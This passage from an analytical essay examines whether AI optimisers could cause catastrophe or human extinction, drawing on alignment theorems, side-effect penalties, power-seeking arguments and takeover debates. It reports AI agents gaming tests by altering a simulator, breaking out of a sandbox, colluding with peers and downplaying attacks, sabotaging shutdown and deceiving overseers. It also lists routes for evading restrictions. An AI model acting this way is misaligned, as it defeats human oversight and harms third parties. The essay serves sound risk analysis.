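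Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy objective is to keep the number of outages low and have the software pass tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, risking a catastrophic blackout, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could rule out this trick once it knew about it, but they argue that there are far too many others to list in advance.

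The theorem also uses a *safety threshold*, the true value below which an outcome counts as catastrophic. This threshold lies between the value an ignorant agent would achieve, which is roughly that of life before the AI, and the value a capable agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. The theorem also uses the *attainability* of an outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be.

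For the agent to reach the threshold on average, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about what people value:

I ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome and *v* is the safety threshold. The baseline term *b* is the average true value from optimising the best arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation.

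With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the calculation is:

- 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) = 2.82
- 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = −0.49
- (2.82 − 0.49) × 1,000,000 ≈ 2.3 million bits

The factor of a million is needed because most good outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank enough good alternatives for the agent to find one it can bring about.

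Storing 2.3 million bits takes only about 290 kilobytes, as much as the plain text of a short novel. But people often convey their preferences to AI systems by choosing between two options. Each choice gives at most one bit, so conveying 2.3 million bits this way would take at least 2.3 million choices.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The formula gives requirements that large only if arbitrary outcomes are almost never acceptable. Cutting the baseline term from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the requirement only from 2.3 million to 5.6 million bits. Nobody has measured the baseline term or the attainability for a real system, so the theorem can show how the requirement would grow but can't give its actual size.

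### If outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so we learn nothing about other outcomes from knowing that people hate one of them. That assumption is false, since someone who objects to a flood in one street will also object to a flood in the next. The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable.

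Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

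The answer depends heavily on that last claim. For example, a group might contain a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If they are either all possible or all impossible, the group's attainability is still one in a million, and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is possible independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is, and the requirement drops to about 4 bits. The true requirement must lie somewhere between these figures, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

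### Limited capability

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns a weaker agent, one they penalise for departing too far from what an ignorant agent would do. Suppose some ignorant policies might turn out better than others. Then for any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy with that much information, and some limit on the agent, with which the agent does better than the best ignorant policy.

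Similarly, in the land example, a machine that can raise production from 2 to at most 5 does only good, but a machine with the same proxy that can raise it to 9.999 does great harm.

This theorem is reassuring about narrow optimisers, but it proves only that a suitable limit exists. It doesn't give designers a way to find that limit, and the gain might be tiny. Developers often keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Both methods limit the agent, but nobody knows in advance exactly where benefit turns into harm.

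### Why the fungus isn't an ignorant agent

Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, and a coding agent that typed at random would never get its changes accepted. This conclusion does not extend to everything without a mind, because the chytrid fungus has driven species extinct.

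The fungus is simple and mindless, but it carries information about its surroundings because natural selection has fitted it to amphibian skin over a very long time. Its spores can swim to a frog, and its enzymes can break down the skin. It is therefore not an "uninformed" policy, which the paper defines as one with no information at all about the world or about what people value. A random stretch of DNA would be uninformed in this sense, and it would not kill frogs.

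The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the frog extinctions. In the theorem, capability means information about the world that helps to select actions, and a mind is only one possible source of that information. Knight's router, for example, got it from its programmers.

The model also assumes that ignorant behaviour is safe. A monkey hitting keys does no harm if the laptop is disconnected, but it might flood a valley if the keys control a dam. Marklund and colleagues define their starting value by the *best* ignorant policy, which may be to do nothing, and expect other ignorant policies to do about as well in the settings they have in mind. That expectation seems reasonable for an untrained robot, but less so for a system that people have connected to powerful machinery.

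The theorem's agent knows exactly how the world works and chooses the best possible policy, so its competence is much broader than the fungus's. The fungus is competent only at living on amphibians, so it poses no threat to birds.

Eight months later, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) handled this better. Its definition starts from the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A catastrophe moves that value towards what people would get from a world that had developed without any connection to their preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase barely changes the value. In one simple grid simulation, the two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has moved it halfway.

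Marklund and colleagues compare a misaligned AI to people who clear a rainforest, harming the animals without meaning to. They also note that humans need oxygen because humans evolved on a planet that has it, and nobody chose the level to suit us. When cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen, they poisoned microbes that had evolved without it.

But the definition measures catastrophe by the designer's preferences alone. If the designer doesn't value frogs, an agent could wipe out every frog species and still not count as catastrophic.

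### Penalising side effects

If nobody can list everything that matters, a designer might instead penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that holds every omitted attribute constant can't do harm, because any rise in its proxy then raises true value too. But it may not do much good. For example, if 2 square kilometres are in production and the other 8 are habitat, the agent can do nothing, because there is no spare land.

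Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach. A state that takes *N* steps to reach counts as γ to the power *N*, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a state one step away counts as 0.9, a state ten steps away as 0.35, and an unreachable state as 0. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, just as extinction makes every state with the living species unreachable.

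The penalty needs a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including natural change. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. A robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might then put the vase back, because the vase would have smashed without the robot. Researchers therefore often use *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly or penalise doing nothing.

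*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), looks at the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

R is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve an auxiliary goal afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

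For example, an agent could score 10, 20 and 30 on three auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and 10, 14 and 36 after some action. The absolute changes are 0, 6 and 6, which add up to 12, or 0.2 of the original total of 60. If the action earns a reward of 0.8 and doing nothing earns 0, the agent acts when λ is 3, because 0.8 − 0.6 is positive, but not when λ is 5, because 0.8 − 1.0 is negative. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring new abilities.

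*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, reports that even random auxiliary goals made agents cautious while still letting them do their tasks. The method also compared well with one based on reachability. However, these tests used small grid worlds. Overman and Bayati list three limits of the original method. It requires calculating the best way to achieve every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm. Their own version lets a group of overseers flag risky actions and adjusts λ after each mistake, which kept violations close to a chosen rate in two tests. A target rate suits mistakes that people can repair, but extinction is irreversible.

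*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that these methods protect the agent's own options. A pump controller might keep all its options after a snail in a nearby spring has died out. If the program has no data about the snail, the extinction doesn't remove any state that the program represents. The agent also discounts the future, as Clark's whale owner does, so delayed harm tends to drop out of the calculation.

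An agent can also learn which changes are irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work in which agents learn this from the order of events. An agent that often sees vases break, and never sees a broken one become whole, can learn to avoid breaking them. This works for common accidents, but an agent is unlikely to see enough extinctions to learn from them.

Recent research measures the side effects of AI agents that can change real files and settings. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. Success at the task can make such harm easy to miss. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) contains 201 tasks with explicit limits on what the agent may change. But somebody had to write those limits for each kind of task, which is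 feasible for a calendar or customer database but much harder for a river or forest.

### Updating the objective

People can also correct a proxy as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the proxy always counts whatever people currently value most per unit of resources. In the land example, an extra unit of production is worth 1/*x* and an extra unit of habitat 1/*y*. More production is worthwhile until *x* reaches 5, and then the owner should stop the machine or change its proxy.

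The guarantee depends on how fast production expands between checks. Suppose the owner checks every four weeks, starting from *x* = 2. If production expands by half a square kilometre a week, the owner finds *x* at 4 and lets the machine continue, then finds *x* at 6 and stops the machine. The true value is then 3.18, almost the best possible. If production expands by 2 square kilometres a week, all the habitat is gone by the first check.

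The machine must also be efficient, giving up omitted attributes only as much as raising its proxy requires. Without this assumption, a machine might ruin something valuable for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Knight's router would fail this condition. In theory, the two remedies work best together. If people keep updating the proxy, and the machine leaves everything else untouched each time, the world approaches the best possible state.

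Marklund and colleagues also favour updating the objective, because their main theorem applies to one that people fix in advance. An agent that keeps learning could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and people wouldn't have to foresee every problem. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent catastrophe.

The historical record is mixed. Governments twice changed what CFC producers could profit from, and the damage was slow enough for both corrections to help. Scientists identified the cause of the frog declines only after the worst of them, and nobody could have given the fungus a new objective. The theory also requires that the machine doesn't stop people from changing its proxy, and a trading program has no way to stop them.

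## What general intelligence adds to the risk

A trading program can't stop its owners from giving it a new objective, but a more capable agent might try. People who think general intelligence brings a special risk usually mention this difference, along with such an agent's ability to find new ways to reach its goal and to keep going without human help. We can roughly check each claim against the earlier cases.

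| Case | Objective | Omitted or undervalued | Source of reach | General intelligence | Stopped or undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oxygen producers** | Descendants | Other microbes | Self-replication, air and sea | None | Nobody existed to try |
| **Rats on islands** | Descendants | Island birds | Human ships, then breeding | None in the rats; sailors carried them | People have cleared many islands, but the lost birds are gone |
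| **Chytrid fungus** | Descendants | Any one frog species | Self-replication and human trade | None in the fungus | No treatment has proved itself in the wild |
| **Whale and bison hunting** | Profit | Living animals | Ships, rifles, railways and markets | A great deal | Yes, but late, and recovery is uneven |
| **Fossil fuels** | Mainly profit | Damage from warming | Worldwide demand for energy | A great deal | People can stop further warming but can't feasibly reverse it within a century |
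| **CFCs** | Mainly profit | The ozone layer | Worldwide sales and very stable gases | A great deal | A treaty stopped nearly all production, and ozone is recovering |
| **Flash-crash selling program** | A share of trading volume | Price and time | Access to linked markets | None in the program | Exchanges cancelled the worst trades |
| **Knight's router** | None, because of a fault | Not applicable | Market access and credit | None in the program | Staff stopped it after 45 minutes, but most losses stood |
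| **Drug-design program** | Predicted toxicity, by its owners' choice | Safety | None, unless somebody makes the molecules | None in the program | Its owners can delete the designs |
| **Boat program** | Points in a game | Finishing the race | The boat's controls | None in the program | Anyone could close the game |
| **OpenAI's agents, July 2026** | Mainly a passing score | Limits of the task and other people's systems | OpenAI's computers, plus access the agents found | A great deal | Yes, within days, except for the copied data |

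In these cases, the scale of the damage matches reach much better than it matches intelligence. Cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere without any intelligence. Skilled chemists worked on the drug-design program, but it had no effect outside a computer. The comparison is less clear for hunting and industry, because people used their intelligence to gain reach. Of the software in the table, only the July agents planned ways to extend their own reach.

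### Finding another route

Most of the narrow optimisers in these cases could run into an obstacle they had no way round. A disease that infects only one species runs short of hosts, and a trading program stops when the exchange disconnects it. A general agent can treat the obstacle as another problem to solve. When fin whales proved too fast for whalers, someone invented a better harpoon. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the software store that its agents had misused, and within a day of the restart new agents had found another way to reach the internet.

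Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. One step in the argument is that restrictions eventually fail against a powerful enough agent, which could get round them in several ways:

- It could act through people or organisations. An agent in the British tests attempted this when it invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer.
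- It could copy itself elsewhere, or build tools that the restrictions don't cover.
- It could disable the restriction, because every lock and monitor is part of the world that the agent can change.
- It could do something its designers hadn't foreseen. The boat program did this in a small way when it circled the lagoon.

This step assumes an agent with no upper limit on its abilities, but real agents run out of ways to reach their goals. For example, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still attacking it.

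Kovarik and colleagues also doubt that anyone can settle the question with a simple model. A useful model would have to represent people as part of an environment that the agent can take apart, and include at least one way for the agent to get around its restrictions. They suspect such a model would be too complicated to solve, so current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. This is a fair warning against taking comfort from simple models, and equally against citing one as proof that extinction is coming.

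Natural selection can get round obstacles too. Some rats evolved resistance to the poison warfarin within about a decade of its introduction. But selection works through small inherited changes over many generations, so a population that people wipe out in one season has no time to adapt. The July agents got round obstacles in hours. They could also switch from one kind of method to another, which no rat population can do, although the agents worked only through computers.

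### Resisting correction

Revenue is an instrumental goal for almost every company, and staying switched on could be one for a machine. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The robot's goal is to win at chess.
2. It can't win when it is off, so it resists anyone who tries to switch it off.
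3. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it tries to acquire both.
4. It can't win if somebody destroys it, so it breaks into other machines and copies itself onto them.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that the robot would want to spread its copies over a wide area, so that losing any one of them would matter less.

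This robot has a narrow goal but general abilities. Deep Blue also played to win, but it had no concept of a power switch and so no reason to guard one. Companies have people who can foresee threats to their revenue, and DuPont and the oil companies spent years resisting regulation.

In 2012, Bostrom generalised the argument, claiming that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI will disempower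 humanity, Bostrom's followers have to show that it will want power enough to accept that result.

The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether such agents are needed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get the benefits of general intelligence from many separate AI services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. A program that translates a document and then stops has little use for money or for running after the job ends. The best reply is that customers also want agents that can work for days without supervision, and companies build them. In laboratory tests since 2024, some language models have deceived their overseers or sabotaged a shutdown procedure, though how often they do this depends heavily on their instructions.

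### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of Bostrom's argument. It models an agent whose actions move it between a finite set of world states, each with a reward.

Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: room A, room B or being switched off. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so a perfect agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms, being switched off would be best in one case in a hundred.

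Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If the agent can settle somewhere other than shutdown, then for any set of rewards, avoiding shutdown is best under at least as many of the ways to shuffle those rewards among the states as choosing it is.

They define the *power* of a state *s* as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, and E is the average over possible goals. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the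 higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

The theorem covers only perfect agents in a finite world that they can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely perfect. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but haven't proved it. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others. An agent that stays in room A, for example, takes nothing from anybody. By the same reasoning, most perfect agents would avoid smashing a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves them fewer options.

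Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the number of other possible reward assignments doesn't affect what it does. If its designers give the highest reward to being switched off, it will switch itself off. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

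In his other objection, he imagines designers replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Once inside, the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 998 states and there are two rooms outside it, the best state is in Dreamland in 998 cases out of 1,000. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there and stay, so designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. But an intelligent agent might not go there, because it would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, counting states is also a poor guide to what agents will do about shutdown.

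These objections seriously weaken the theorem as evidence about real systems. The simpler argument still holds, because an agent can't finish a task while it is switched off. How far it would go to stay on depends on how much it values finishing the task compared with everything else, and no theorem about the average goal can determine that.

### From losing species to losing humanity

Most recorded extinctions happened to species that were easy to destroy. Many lived only on islands, and none could work out what was killing them. Humans number more than eight billion and live in almost every environment on land. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People's attempts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fail.

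Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a study of whether an AI could do this. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he explains that his team ignored the question of whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which it conclusively would, and examined three threats:

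- **Nuclear war.** There are more than 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to contaminate all farmland. Even the worst fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would be hard to reach.
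- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave habitable places, if only near the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. For example, to leave only 5,000 of 8.2 billion people alive, a disease would have to kill all but about six in every ten million.

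Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have it as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. No narrow optimiser in the table has more than one or two of them. This is the best evidence against the claim that a narrow program could cause human extinction by itself.

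Vermeer's requirement for an extinction objective is the most doubtful. The chytrid fungus wiped out frog species without one, and Bostrom's hypothetical machine destroys people only as a result of making paperclips. The requirement makes sense for war and disease, because something would have to pursue the survivors. It is less convincing for greenhouse gases, which an industry might make for profit and which last for centuries or longer. People would probably notice the emissions, as they did when air measurements led them to illegal CFC production in China, but they might not stop them, just as they have not stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

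In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI in control of humanity would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that extinction would require a single attack that kills everyone at once. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest step and the one a narrow program could least plausibly manage.

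Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent disasters: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a future in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over what happens. Their typical path to disaster runs from a hazardous use of AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a catastrophe for civilisation, failed recovery and finally a permanent loss. Each of the six transitions needs its own evidence. If each had an even chance of happening, independently of the others, only one hazard in 64 would end in permanent loss.

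But the transitions may not be independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying all their probabilities together. General intelligence is one reason for this caution. A disease or a faulty program that gets past one safeguard usually has no special advantage against the next. An agent trying to get through the whole sequence can prepare for all the safeguards together, and whatever helps it defeat the people who intervene may also help it defeat those who try to rebuild. The argument that an optimiser could cause human extinction therefore depends much more on planning than the argument that it could wipe out snails or frogs.

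### Carrying on without people

Knight's router would have stopped if the power had failed, and an oil field stops producing if nobody repairs the pumps. Today's advanced AI similarly runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and the supply chains for all of these depend on huge numbers of human workers. Omohundro's dispersed copies would protect the chess robot against the loss of one building, but not against a general loss of electricity. Fix's argument that machines can't yet sustain themselves is therefore a strong objection to the idea that current software could wipe out humanity and keep running afterwards.

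Even if a narrow system broke down early, it could leave a problem that people couldn't fix. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet after the power station that emitted it closes, and a disease can spread without further help from whoever released it.

Dependence on people limits a narrow system much as dependence on a single host limits a disease. A general agent could foresee this limit and avoid seriously harming people until it no longer needed them. This would make it safer in the short term but more dangerous later, particularly if people had meanwhile built automated mines and factories for their own purposes. Nobody has built an industrial system that can run and reproduce itself without people, so this danger depends on future technology as well as on intelligence.

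### Restraint

General intelligence has also prevented a great deal of harm. Only people could discover why the ozone layer was thinning, negotiate the Montreal Protocol, or vote for a moratorium on whaling. A pump controller with broad knowledge of the world could warn the farmer that the last snails are about to die, which a controller with no data about snails can't do.

Thorstad similarly thinks a system trained on most areas of human knowledge is less likely to make the mistakes about goals that simple agents have made. Researchers trained one such agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it hoarded them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, then caused deforestation where there were few. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider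 giving everyone tumours for the sake of research.

Broader knowledge probably prevents many crude misunderstandings. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task. Many of the July agents joined the attack even though they had written that it was outside their task.

In the successful cases, most of the pressure to stop came from people outside the business. University chemists warned about CFCs, and governments imposed the limits. An AI developer might try to copy this by having some AI systems watch others. The July break-in gives reason to doubt that this would work, since the agents tended to help their peers and METR's AI readers sometimes played down what the attackers had done.

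### A difference of kind or of degree?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think general intelligence changes the problem completely once it far exceeds our own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their best argument is that engineers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. People have usually corrected harmful systems only after the harm had begun, which supports part of the argument. Whaling nations agreed to the moratorium after populations of the largest whales had collapsed, and OpenAI changed its practices after the break-in.

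The argument also requires the system to have goals that give it a reason to remove humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because training selects for behaviour, which makes the resulting goals hard to predict, much as evolution produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. The strongest reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a system and retrain it, and they will see many failures in weaker systems before they build one that can't be stopped. This is reassuring only to the extent that lessons from weaker systems apply to systems that can't be stopped. OpenAI found that cheating became more common as training went on, so developers can't assume that more training will improve a system's goals. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain about the outcome than this evidence justifies.

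Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a sudden takeover of this sort a *decisive* risk. She contrasts it with an *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. In her imagined 2040, faked media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have taken over networks of household devices. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

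Smaller harms from AI can build up across the economy and politics without superintelligence, which makes this the most natural way for narrow AI to contribute to a catastrophe on the largest scale. In 2010, for example, separate trading programs amplified one another's mistakes. Kasirzadeh thinks this gradual risk and the risk from superintelligence call for different precautions. She would put the development of the most advanced systems under central international control, as with nuclear weapons, and have a network of regulators watch for the smaller harms as they build up.

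Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to the rest of the world. But connections also help people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and countries were vaccinating people within a year. A blackout severe enough to end modern society would also shut down most of the AI systems that were making matters worse. Kasirzadeh makes a good case that AI could contribute to a severe collapse, but a weaker case that the collapse would be permanent. Her scenario also doesn't show how everyone would die.

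*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Krueger and others, describes another slow route. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. A government that taxes a few AI companies instead of millions of wages has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. It can also use some of the money to resist their demands.

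This route requires AI with broad abilities, since a chess program can't replace a workforce, but it doesn't require any machine to seek power. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil without needing most of its citizens to produce it, yet it still answers to them because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Good laws might protect people in the same way when wealth comes from AI. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that Norway still needs its people as teachers, nurses, soldiers and police, whereas advanced AI might remove nearly all these needs at once. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions doesn't make disempowerment permanent if people keep the right and the practical ability to take them back.

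In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a continuation of earlier technology. They argue that powerful methods take decades to spread through an economy because organisations and laws change slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power. A company wouldn't let an AI run a factory until it had proved itself in less important work, so a paperclip maximiser would reveal its faults long before anyone gave it power over the whole planet. In their view, access limits, audits and automatic shut-offs could control a capable system even if its goals were imperfect. Most of the narrow cases fit this view, because the optimiser's reach came from outside the program and people could have withheld it.

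The July break-in is the strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, when faults are supposed to be harmless, and they gained access that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the sandbox was badly secured, that people repaired most of the damage, and that better security is a normal remedy. That answer holds for agents that people can still detect and shut out, but it would fail against one that could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them. The two sides disagree about whether anyone will ever build such an agent.

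Part of the dispute is about what counts as a difference of kind. A fungus that spreads from each infected frog to 0.9 others on average soon fades, while a very similar strain that spreads to 1.1 starts an outbreak. Control over an AI agent could depend on a similarly small difference. An agent that gets round one safeguard in ten may be only a little less capable than one that gets round them as fast as people can build them, but people would lose control only of the more capable one. The chytrid fungus has no intelligence and is already beyond control in the wild. But it can't infect birds, whereas a general agent beyond control might find ways to harm almost anything.
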